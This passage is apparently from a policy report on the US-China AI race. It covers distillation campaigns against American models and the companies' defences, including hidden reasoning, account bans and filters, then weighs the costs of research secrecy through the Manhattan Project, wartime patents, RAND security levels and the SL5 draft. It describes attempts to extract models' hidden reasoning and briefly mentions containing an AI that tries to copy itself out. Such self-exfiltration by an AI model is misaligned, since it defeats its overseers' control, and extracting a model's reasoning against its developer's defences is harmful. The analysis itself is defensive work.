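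The ministry's charge of a double standard has some merit. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). But Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K2.5's weights, while Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude without permission. The American complaint is much stronger against the fraudulent accounts than against distillation itself, which isn't illegal.

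On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity it had found dated from the first week of July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Anthropic announced its new defences on 12 October.

For its November investigation, Reuters relied on Chinese sources rather than American accusations, reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba's researchers, for instance, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. The government documents encourage industry to use distillation but don't direct companies to use American models.

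The documents show that distillation is common, but the projects Reuters describes mostly produced smaller models for particular purposes. The documents can't show how much distillation contributed to a model like Kimi K3.

### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the primary factor.

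Toner's view fits the evidence better. The millions of exchanges show that Chinese companies find distillation worth a lot of effort, but we can't tell from them how good their models would have been without it. The American companies also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, supports chip export controls and argues that people are wrong to take Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, since much of that progress comes from American models.

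A rival that relies on distillation also stays behind by at least the time it needs to collect the answers and train on them. If it starts on the day the leader releases a model, collects answers for two months and needs three more to train and release its own, its model arrives five months after the leader's. A rival can start collecting quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

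According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Z.ai distilled hacking skills from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. In October, GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

A company that distils a rival's models can still overtake that rival. Copying saves compute that the company can use for its own research, and a company only a few months behind needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead than one further back. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's conclusion that China "can never get ahead" because it distils American models would be true only of a company that did nothing else.

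### Why selling a model opens this route

A company can prevent distillation completely by not selling its model, but then it earns nothing from the model. Delaying the release by a month delays a distilled copy by about a month. But the company loses that month's sales, which would have helped pay for chips, the largest American advantage, and its customers may get used to another product.

Delaying a release also works badly if only one company does it. If Anthropic holds a model back while OpenAI sells an equally good one, a Chinese company can learn from OpenAI's. Anthropic bears the cost of the delay, and the American lead hardly changes. A company that limits the release of its best model but keeps selling an older one has a similar problem, though the rival then learns from a weaker model. Anthropic says that Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model, found the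 defences too hard to get through and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

Most companies therefore keep selling and try to turn away only the customers who are building a competitor. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says it has refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic for this reason. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million.

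### Countermeasures and what they cost honest users

The simplest defence is to check who the customer is. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. Students and small companies therefore have to prove more about themselves before they can use the model, and some will choose a product with looser checks.

Companies also hide their models' reasoning and show a summary instead. OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on either the teacher model's exact reasoning or only summaries of it. The copies trained on the exact reasoning became better at coding and defensive security work. OpenAI also attacked its own models to try to recover their hidden reasoning. The average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

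Hiding a model's reasoning hurts honest customers. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects that they pay for those tokens and need them to see what an AI agent did and why. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so without it a harmful process may run longer before anyone stops it. This is a serious drawback in a field where people worry about controlling agents. A company could reduce it by showing the full reasoning to customers whose identity it has checked, but every additional reader makes the reasoning harder to protect.

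Anthropic has also limited how developers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, so some have had to rewrite their software. Anthropic offers a stopgap on its help page but warns that it can make the model produce many more tokens.

Companies monitor usage for patterns that aren't visible in any single request, such as thousands of similar questions from accounts that seem to work together. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has also charged for certain requests that its filters block, to make repeated attempts expensive (KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*).

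The filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even at that low rate, the filters on a popular product could block many honest requests. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a distiller, and the filters catch all of these but also block 0.1% of honest requests. Out of ten million requests, they would stop 10,000 from distillers and nearly 10,000 from honest customers, some of whom would be charged for an answer they never got.

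Anthropic estimates that its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The figure comes from its own platform, so it doesn't show whether those companies now collect more elsewhere. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic also doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

Even a reduction of that size may not remove most of the benefit. If Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges fell by 99%, about 1.5 million would be left, nearly twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. An outsider would need more than 800,000, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and could choose the best examples. Z.ai's 3.4 million exchanges would fall to only 34,000. The defences should therefore hurt small campaigns much more than the largest ones.

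RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) suggests that technical measures are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse, and that broader policies may be needed. Bessent said in July that sanctions were an option. Toner prefers measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing information about attacks, because a company that concentrates on distillation may neglect break-ins and disloyal staff.

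### What the wider gap in late 2026 shows

The gap seems to have grown from four months early in 2026 to six or seven in the autumn, but the figures aren't directly comparable, so it may not have widened at all. The apparent growth is therefore weak evidence that the new defences are working.

If the gap did widen, the defences came too late to be the cause. Anthropic began restricting new accounts on 31 August and announced its results on 12 October. The Chinese models that Epoch AI measured in September and October must have learned mostly from answers their developers had collected before then. A training run takes about three months, so the first models noticeably weakened by the defences should appear around the beginning of 2027.

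Later still, on 16 November, Washington said it would further limit China's access to advanced chips. Earlier export controls may have contributed to the gap, along with the huge data centres that American companies are building. In April, before any of the new defences, Epoch AI warned that both could widen the gap, and quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, who thought it might be growing.

The effects of the two policies will still be hard to separate in 2027, because a company with fewer chips can't make full use of the answers it collects. The best clue will be which models fall behind. If the defences matter most, the gap should grow fastest in coding and tool use, which the companies targeted most heavily, and for the companies that relied most on Claude. A chip shortage should slow all Chinese developers that can't get enough compute elsewhere, including those that never distilled an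 American model.

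## Estimating how much secrecy slows the leader

Rules that keep knowledge from a rival usually keep it from some of the leader's own researchers too, which slows their work. Aschenbrenner said he would accept working at 90% speed in exchange for keeping American secrets. At that speed, a year's work takes about 13 months and ten days. But he chose the figure to make an argument and didn't measure it. The actual slowdown depends on which rules a company adopts and whose work they interrupt.

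### How secrecy costs time

Secrecy reduces the number of people who look at each problem, which makes leaks less likely but also makes flaws more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose a training method contains a flaw, and each person who sees the method has a 5% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one person notices is 87% if 40 people see the method and 23% if only five do. If each person also has a 1% chance of leaking the method in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for that year is 67% with 40 people and 95% with five.

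Teams that can't see each other's work repeat it, including experiments that another team already knows will fail. A researcher who waits two days for permission to run each one-day experiment, with nothing else to do in the meantime, finishes a third as many experiments as one who needs no permission. Some security rules forbid useful tools, such as AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. Background checks lengthen hiring and exclude some good candidates. The leader also loses the improvements that outside researchers and allied countries would have made if they had seen its results.

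### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, relied on compartmentalization, giving each person only the knowledge their task required. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Groves worried about small leaks as well as large ones. In a passage from his memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, he wrote that every intelligence organisation learns a great deal by combining published fragments. In June 1943, security officials advised him to stop surveilling Leo Szilard because they had found nothing. Groves refused because he thought one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information, according to OSTI's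 *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

*Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) explains that Groves also saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many components of the project. From that point of view, compartmentalization seems to slow the work very little, because someone who operates a valve in a factory doesn't need to know what the factory makes.

Szilard worked on the research side of the project, where people often can't tell in advance what they need to know. In February 1944 he prepared notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the army took over. The notes, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), list five delays that he blamed on compartmentalization.

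The most serious delay concerned the bomb itself. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied how uranium splits, while Harold Urey worked on separating its rare isotope. From the autumn of 1940, secrecy rules kept the two groups from talking freely. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant measurements but didn't realise that the separated isotope could make a small bomb. The US government learned this in mid-1941 from Britain, where a handful of physicists were free to discuss both subjects. Szilard also thought he could have introduced a better way of making uranium metal in 1941 if he had known that Urey's project had the necessary compound. He couldn't act on the idea until mid-1942.

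Szilard estimated the length of only one of the five delays. In January 1942, officials told him to stop talking to the physicist Edward Teller, who did not yet have clearance. Szilard believed that because of this, project scientists took six months longer to recognise how important it was to purify plutonium.

Szilard described a related problem as the "question-answer" game. If engineers asked the Chicago scientists how far apart reactors had to be for safety, and told them nothing else, the scientists would assume the worst and answer ten miles. The first three reactors in the Pacific Northwest stood ten miles apart, on a site that needed 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railway. Szilard thought scientists who saw the whole plan would have suggested a compromise between safety and speed.

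Szilard wasn't a neutral witness, because officials had repeatedly shut him out of discussions. Poor management, rather than secrecy, caused many of the delays in his notes, including four months lost on a contractor that the scientists considered unsuitable. Some of his forecasts were too gloomy. He doubted that gaseous diffusion had more than an even chance of working, but it worked. He also wrote that no scientist had ever betrayed his government in wartime, although Fuchs was already spying for the Soviet Union by then.

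Even if Szilard was right about the six months, the bomb may not have come six months late. A delay in one part of a project delays the whole only if everything else has to wait for that part. On the other hand, Szilard thought the greatest loss was in methods that nobody discovered, and he admitted he couldn't estimate it. His examples are more useful than his figure. In several of them, one group had a fact needed by another group, which didn't know enough to ask for it.

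Los Alamos was an exception to the rule. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that difficult problems required weekly scientific meetings and other exchanges, so senior scientists could talk openly as long as they stayed "inside the fence". They designed and built the bombs almost from scratch in less than three years. We can't tell how much of that speed came from open discussion, since there was no closed Los Alamos to compare it with. The openness also gave Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who worked there, access to more secrets.

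### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

Patents provide a better test because the US government kept thousands of inventions secret and then let them become public almost all at once. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent for as long as necessary. It issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering inventions from radar to synthetic materials. On 30 November 1945, it lifted nearly all the remaining orders.

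Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found 8,475 of the secret patent applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The study left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after the war. It measured follow-on invention by checking whether later patents cited the secret ones.

Officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as others from the same field and year. Gross therefore used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. An invention filed in 1940 might stay secret for five years, while one filed in mid-1945 stayed secret for a few months. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then checked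 whether the difference changed with the filing date.

Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. In another of Gross's estimates, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that the United States lost a generation of follow-on inventions because of secrecy, but that inventors didn't permanently forget the original ideas.

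Gross found no such effect on the patents of government research contractors. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with reliable partners, which may explain the difference. If so, a restriction slows the leader much less when the people who can build on a result can get it. But contractors also had a government customer to pay for further work, so we can't attribute the whole difference to sharing.

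Companies also changed what they worked on. If a company had no government contracts and many of its inventions were made secret, it tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks a real fall in research is more likely, because the effect was strongest among small companies, which usually find it harder than large ones to protect inventions without patents.

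The orders seem to have kept the secrets, since new technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945. So the United States got the protection it wanted, but the secrecy also led to fewer inventions.

Lifting a single order early also took two to six months because four agencies had to agree, and officials tended to leave the order in place out of caution. An AI company with a seven-month lead could lose most of it waiting for such a decision. Rules that expire by default avoid this problem. Since 1951, American secrecy orders have expired after a year unless the agency renews them.

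Modern secrecy orders are much rarer. The Patent Office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications, compared with about one in 25 during the war. Gross cites a 2020 study by de Rassenfosse and colleagues that used modern orders to argue for disclosing patents. He also cites other recent work that found benefits from making patents easier to read or publishing them sooner. Some legal scholars doubt that other inventors learn much from patents, because companies write them vaguely and much of the information is available elsewhere. This objection applies less to the wartime orders, which banned disclosure by any route.

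### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop. The same five attackers apply to both model weights and algorithmic insights, but the protective measures differ. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table combines RAND's attacker definitions with examples of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for protecting insights.

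| Level | Attacker | A researcher's working day when the company protects insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Almost normal, with software that watches important computers for intruders |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sensitive results go only to teams that need them, over approved channels |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | No personal devices for research, limits on copying and screenshots, formal access lists and software that looks for unusual behaviour |
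| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | No outside AI coding assistants, two people needed to open the most sensitive material, searches at the exit and limits on foreign travel |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | No remote work on insights, no access to more than one top compartment, and possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to have little effect on daily work. At level 3, staff begin to notice the restrictions, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole company operates. At level 5, the rules have no exceptions, even when a system is down.

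A company can choose different levels for different assets. For example, it could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks a rival is more likely to target the weights.

Protecting insights disrupts research more than protecting weights does, because researchers need to discuss insights but most don't need their own copy of the weights. From level 2 up, RAND's benchmark requires weights to stay on servers and off laptops, but staff can still send questions to the model and read its answers.

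A company can also protect a large file by limiting how fast data leaves the building. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost 11 months to copy it out. But a page explaining a training method would get through in a fraction of a second, and someone could memorise it. To stop that leak, the company has to restrict meetings, documents and people.

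### The SL5 standard

In March 2026, a group of security specialists published a first draft of rules for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). They wrote it with help from AI companies, data centre operators and former government officials. They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029 while continuing to innovate quickly. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, reaching level 5 without losing productivity will require unprecedented coordination.

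The draft tries to save researchers' time by applying the strictest rules to only a small part of the company. The weights of the most capable models stay in weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of computers that run only approved code. A larger network surrounds the enclaves and is also cut off from the internet, but researchers can test new ideas more freely there. AI models can run experiments on this network in confined environments without a human fully reviewing each piece of code. The network may connect several sites, so engineers could work from a secure office in San Francisco instead of moving to a remote data centre.

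Work inside an enclave would still be slow. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively, because every program would need testing and a digital signature first. Each enclave would be confined to one site, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. These limits could make it impossible to train a model across several sites, though Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. All outside data would also go through a separate screening area, although nobody yet has a reliable way to detect tampering by a skilled attacker.

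The draft proposes a way to preserve productivity but doesn't measure how well it works. Like the Los Alamos arrangement, it would allow freer work inside a strong outer barrier. This would probably slow work less than barriers between all the teams, but an insider in the wider network could still learn a great deal.

### How large the slowdown is

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, warned in a talk on data centres and model weights (*Security*, 2025) that the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. She considers government clearances too slow for the industry and notes that many of its technical staff aren't US citizens. She also doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to be near a data centre.

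The available estimates measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Six months lost on one problem | His own experience |
| Gross | Patents from 1945 nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer | Thousands of wartime patents |
| Aschenbrenner | 90% speed would be acceptable | A figure chosen for an argument |
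| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Little burden at levels 1 and 2, noticeable limits at 3, major changes at 4 and 5 | Consultation with 20 experts |
| Thiergart | Extreme compartmentalization too costly | Judgement from work with AI companies |

Only Gross measured the effect across many cases, and those cases were inventions from the 1940s. The 15% can't be converted into a 15% slowdown for an AI company, because citations don't measure research time. The statements about AI are based on judgement.

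RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile, but those who wanted them generally didn't dispute that they would be expensive. The costs probably are high, since supporters of a policy have little reason to exaggerate them.

A leading company that hasn't yet measured its own slowdown could assume 2% for level 2, 10% for level 3 and 30% for level 5. These figures are guesses, spaced far enough apart to test whether the decision depends on the size of the slowdown. If a restriction looks worthwhile at 10% but not at 30%, the company should measure the actual slowdown before going further.

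### The cost to safety research and outside scrutiny

Safety researchers may lose more time than their colleagues. Some of them study a model's internal workings, which requires direct access to the weights. Under the SL5 draft, this work would take place inside the enclaves. Suppose a researcher wants to run 20 short analyses, each depending on the result of the last. Without restrictions, that might take an afternoon. If each analysis needs a new program that takes a day to test and approve, the series would take four working weeks.

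Researchers looking for better training methods can often start with small models outside the enclave. But researchers who want to know whether the newest model deceives its users have to test that model, though they don't always need its weights, since they can learn a lot from its answers. A company that measures only how fast its models improve could therefore miss much of the damage secrecy does to safety work.

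Strict compartmentalization also makes it harder to see how risks combine. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one top compartment, so a safety team might not be allowed to examine the training method and the monitoring system together. Szilard made a similar complaint, writing that scientists often recognised a mistake when officials made it, but that officials took four or eight months to admit it. He wanted a permanent board of experts that could hear objections from every part of the project.

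Outsiders would find it even harder to discover a problem. RAND's level 4 includes reviews of what staff publish and rules for their social media accounts. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest clearance who enters the most protected areas must be escorted constantly by someone who has it, and the company logs everything the visitor does. An outside evaluator could work under these conditions, but the company would control who came in and what they saw. RAND's level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, which matters more as other ways of discovering a problem disappear.

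Security can also make AI safer. A thief who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, so preventing theft keeps the safeguards in place. Thiergart and colleagues add that many defences against foreign states would also help contain an AI model that tried to copy itself out of the company. So not all the time that security takes from safety researchers is a loss to safety. The leader should still give them priority in the approval queue and let at least a few of them see work across compartments.

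### Cheap measures and early preparation

Supporters of stronger security can fairly reply that a company can start with cheaper measures than exit searches and living quarters. Many level 2 measures cost little, such as encrypting laptops, training staff and closing the accounts of people who leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many AI companies may already do most of this. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most of the leading companies were completing level 2 and moving towards level 3, though some were well behind. A company that hasn't finished the cheap measures can improve its security without settling the argument about the expensive ones.

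Preparation can also make the expensive measures less disruptive. A company can build secure buildings, set up background checks and ask chipmakers for better protection while its researchers keep working. This costs money but takes very little research time. If the company waits until it needs level 5, its researchers may have to stop work while it builds. New security features in chips take years to develop, so the company couldn't buy them at short notice at any price.

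The SL5 group wants prepared companies to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. If the leader is seven months ahead and the switch takes six, the rival will end up only a month from matching what the leader had at the start, even without stealing anything. Level 5 would then mostly protect work done during or after the switch. A leader who wants to protect a particular breakthrough has to start the switch before the breakthrough happens.

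A company that prepares early may build facilities it never needs, or find that the threat has changed before they are ready. It may also feel obliged to use an expensive building once it has one. It makes sense to start with the preparations that take years and set the rules for daily work later, because the company can change a rule much faster than it can build a secure site.

### How a company can measure its own slowdown

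A company can test a restriction by introducing it to some teams before others, ideally in random order. It can then compare how long similar work takes in both groups:

expected time without the rule = restricted teams' time before × (other teams' time after ÷ other teams' time before)

speed under the rule = expected time without the rule ÷ restricted teams' actual time after

Suppose both groups at first take 20 days to get from an idea to a tested result, and six months later the restricted teams take 18 days and the others take 15. Without the rule, the restricted teams would probably have taken 15 days as well, so they are working at 15 ÷ 18, or about 83%, of the speed they could have reached. A manager who looked only at the restricted teams might conclude that the rule had not slowed them, because their time still fell from 20 days to 18, perhaps because of better AI tools.

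The restricted and unrestricted teams being compared should do similar work, and the company should measure safety research separately. It should also check whether the unrestricted teams are waiting for results from the restricted ones, because then both groups slow down and the comparison understates the delay. The company can use records of time spent waiting for approval to find which part of the secrecy rule causes the delay, and fix that part without dropping the whole rule.

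These figures would leave out the loss Szilard described, in which a team doesn't know that another team has what it needs. A few trusted people could look for such cases by reading work from all the compartments every three months. For each problem that two teams worked on separately, they would record when each team got the answer. They could also count how often teams build on each other's results, much as Gross counted citations. The total would still be too low because it would not include ideas that secrecy prevented.

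Finally, the company has to estimate how much the slowdown in research slows its overall progress. Suppose a new model takes nine months, with six months of research followed by a three-month training run that the rule doesn't affect. At 83% speed, the research takes 7.2 months and the whole project takes 10.2. The company then produces models at about 88% of its former speed, so the rule slows its overall progress by about 12%, compared with 17% for research alone.

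## Calculating whether a restriction lengthens the lead

Supporters and opponents of strict secrecy disagree mainly about whether it slows the rival more than it slows the leader. Arithmetic can't settle that, but it can show what each side has to believe about leaks and lost speed.

### The case for a lockdown

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* runs roughly as follows:

1. American companies would be years ahead of Chinese ones in algorithms if they kept their methods secret.
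2. Their security is so poor that China can take those methods almost as soon as they exist.
3. Strict security is feasible and would slow research only moderately, perhaps by 10%.
4. A country that keeps its secrets and works at 90% speed ends up further ahead than one that works at full speed and loses everything.
5. A lead of a year or two leaves time to make AI safe, and a lead of a month or two doesn't.

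He concludes that American companies should lock down their laboratories, with the government's help, and start well before AI can do most human work.

Aschenbrenner expects good methods to be worth as much as having ten to 100 times more compute. He guesses that export controls triple the cost of compute for Chinese companies, but that American laboratories leak methods worth about as much as tripling compute. He thinks the laboratories could stop these leaks because perhaps only a few dozen people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough. Some trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

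He also explains that companies haven't done this because a company that slows down by 10% on its own falls behind its American competitors, while the whole country benefits from its better security. His argument therefore supports a rule for all the leading companies, and a single company could accept every premise and still refuse to go first.

One of Aschenbrenner's historical examples is a measurement from the autumn of 1940, when Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor. Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish it. A few months later Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, made a similar measurement and got it wrong. The German project turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. If Fermi had published, German physicists could have caught the mistake. So withholding one number can matter a great deal when the rival has made a mistake. But the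 example is weak evidence for a general lockdown, because keeping one result out of a journal slows hardly anyone.

### The case that secrecy gains little

The opposing argument also starts from the leaks:

1. A rival that is only months behind will soon discover most of the leader's methods by itself.
2. Much of the rest will reach it anyway, through papers, products, break-ins and staff who change employers.
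3. Secrecy therefore delays a close rival only briefly.
4. Researchers who share their work make faster progress than researchers who can't.

On this view, strict secrecy costs the leader more progress than it costs the rival.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that a company that shared its basic research would probably speed up progress in AI. He also thought that if advanced AI was still far off, the research might spread before it mattered even if the company kept it secret. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) emphasises how quickly knowledge moves with people, and notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage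 short-lived.

Bostrom warns that openness brings competitors closer together, which can make it impossible for the leader to pause. If making an advanced AI controllable takes six months of extra work, a leader with a rival just behind may have to skip that work or give up the lead. He suggests that a project could start open and become closed later. His point about early results holds only while advanced AI is far away. A method discovered in December 2026 may matter within months, before it has had time to spread.

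Both arguments assume large leaks. Aschenbrenner thinks better security can stop them, while the sceptics think most knowledge will get out whatever the leader does. It therefore helps to separate how much knowledge leaks and how much of that leakage a restriction can stop.

### Leaked ideas and lost speed

The calculations that follow are illustrative. They count progress in months at the leader's present pace, so an unrestricted leader advances by 1 each month. The rival advances by u through its own work and by l through leaks. A restriction stops a share s of the leaks and slows the leader by c. Each month, the lead then changes by:

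without the restriction: 1 − u − l

with the restriction: (1 − c) − u − (1 − s) × l

The second line exceeds the first by s × l − c. A restriction therefore lengthens the lead only if:

s × l > c

Suppose the rival makes 0.7 months of progress each month on its own and gets another 0.3 from leaks, so it keeps pace with the leader. A restriction that stops half the leaks reduces the rival's progress by 0.15 months each month. If it also slows the leader by 10%, the lead grows by 0.05 months each month, or 0.6 months a year. If it slows the leader by 20%, the lead shrinks by the same amount. In both cases, a seven-month lead changes by less than a tenth in the first year.

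Aschenbrenner compares 90% speed with total loss, which assumes that a lockdown would stop every leak. With the same leaks and a 10% slowdown, a lockdown would add 2.4 months a year to the lead if it stopped every leak, but subtract 0.3 months a year if it stopped only a quarter of them. Someone can therefore agree with Aschenbrenner about how much leaks and still reject the lockdown because they think it would stop too little.

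Stricter rules usually stop more leaks but also cost more speed. Suppose RAND's security levels 2, 3 and 5 stop 20%, 50% and 90% of the leaks, and slow the leader by the same 2%, 10% and 30% as before. All six figures are guesses. The table gives the change in the lead over a year, in months:

| Monthly progress the rival gets from leaks | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
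| 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | +1.2 | +2.4 | +2.9 |

With these guesses, level 3 beats level 2 once leaks give the rival more than about 0.27 months of progress a month, and level 5 beats level 3 only above 0.5. A leader should compare the extra leaks each step would stop with how much more it would slow the company's own work, because a lockdown may look better than doing nothing and still be worse than moderate rules.

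Release dates alone can mislead a government into thinking a restriction has worked. If the leader and the rival both slow to 90% of their previous pace, the leader is no further ahead in capability. But both now take longer to make the same progress, so a 12-month lead gradually becomes 13.3 months.

### Theft of a whole model

Leaked ideas reduce the lead gradually, but someone who steals the newest model's weights can remove it in a day. If a restriction cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by d, and the lead is G months, it saves d × G months a year on average. A slowdown of c costs 12 × c months a year. The largest slowdown worth accepting is therefore:

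c = d × G / 12

Suppose better security cuts the yearly chance that the weights are stolen from 20% to 5%, so d is 0.15. The closer the rival, the smaller the slowdown this would justify. The limit is 45% for a leader who is 36 months ahead, 15% for one who is 12 months ahead, and about 9% with the present lead of about seven months.

There is little evidence on how likely such a theft is. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, includes a poll from a security workshop in November 2024. Of 27 people, 21 agreed that a state would probably steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. If a theft is more likely than not over five years, and equally likely in each, the yearly chance is at least 13%. Cutting that chance by 15 percentage points would require a somewhat higher starting risk and very good security. Most of the group doubted that even a government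 effort with a budget of more than $100 billion could bring an AI project to level 5 in under six months.

The theft rule assumes that the leader never regains a lead lost to theft. If the rival can run the stolen model but can't build on it, the leader regains the lead by training successors, so the rule allows too large a slowdown. The rule allows too small a slowdown if the stolen model can do AI research, because the rival may then gain more than the original lead.

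Dean's scenario falls between these cases. China is about six months behind until it steals the best American model early in 2027. In April, AI makes research four times as fast in the Chinese project and five times as fast in the American one. By December, the figures are 200 and 1,000 times respectively, so the American project has pulled away again. This is a forecast, but it shows that even a theft of the best model need not end the race.

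If a measure protects both ideas and weights, the leader should count both benefits and can accept a slowdown of up to s × l + d × G / 12. With half the leaks stopped (s = 0.5), leaks of 0.3 (l), a ten-point cut in the yearly chance of theft (d = 0.1) and a seven-month lead (G = 7), the limit is about 21%. An average also hides the risk of a very bad year. A 15% chance of losing 12 months has the same average loss as a certain loss of 1.8 months, but a leader who needs at least six months for safety work would prefer the certain loss.

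### When it's easier to catch up from further behind

So far, the rival has worked at the same speed however far behind it was. In practice, a rival that falls further behind can find more proven ideas to copy and fewer dead ends to explore. To include this, let the rival's own speed rise with the lead:

u = 0.46 + 0.02 × G

When the rival is 12 months behind, it makes 0.7 months of progress a month by itself. Leaks add another 0.3, so the rival keeps pace with the leader and the lead stays at 12 months. If a restriction stops half the leaks and slows the leader by 5%, the leader advances by 0.95 months a month, and the two speeds match again when the lead is 17 months.

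The lead takes years to reach that level. It is about 13 months after one year and about 14 after two. If we adjust the formula so that the lead starts out steady at seven months, the same restriction raises it to eight months after a year and eventually to 12. A leader who needs the extra time in 2027 can expect to gain one month rather than the eventual five.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a similar balance in a model of two countries developing advanced AI. Gan's rival advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader moves at a steady speed, the lead settles at:

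lead = (leader's speed − speed of the rival's own research) / share of the gap that diffusion closes each month

Gan assumes that a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader who stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than six months because diffusion fades as the gap narrows, so the rival has to finish with its own slower research. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time together imply that diffusion supplies about 80% of the rival's progress. With the same catch-up time, the figure would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. The high share comes from the assumed 12 months, which nobody has measured.

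In Gan's main calculation, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, while under the formula above, the rival speeds up by only 2% of the gap. If the second figure were 10%, the restriction that eventually added five months to the lead would add only one, because the rival would catch up more easily and soon make up for the leaks it had lost.

But that assumes secrecy doesn't make catching up harder. If it does, the gain is much larger. With Gan's simpler constant-speed figures, halving diffusion while accepting a 5% slowdown would raise the lead from six months to almost nine within a year and eventually to about 11. In the full model, which leaves out the slowdown from secrecy, halving diffusion lengthens the time the rival needs to catch a stopped leader from 12 to 14.9 months.

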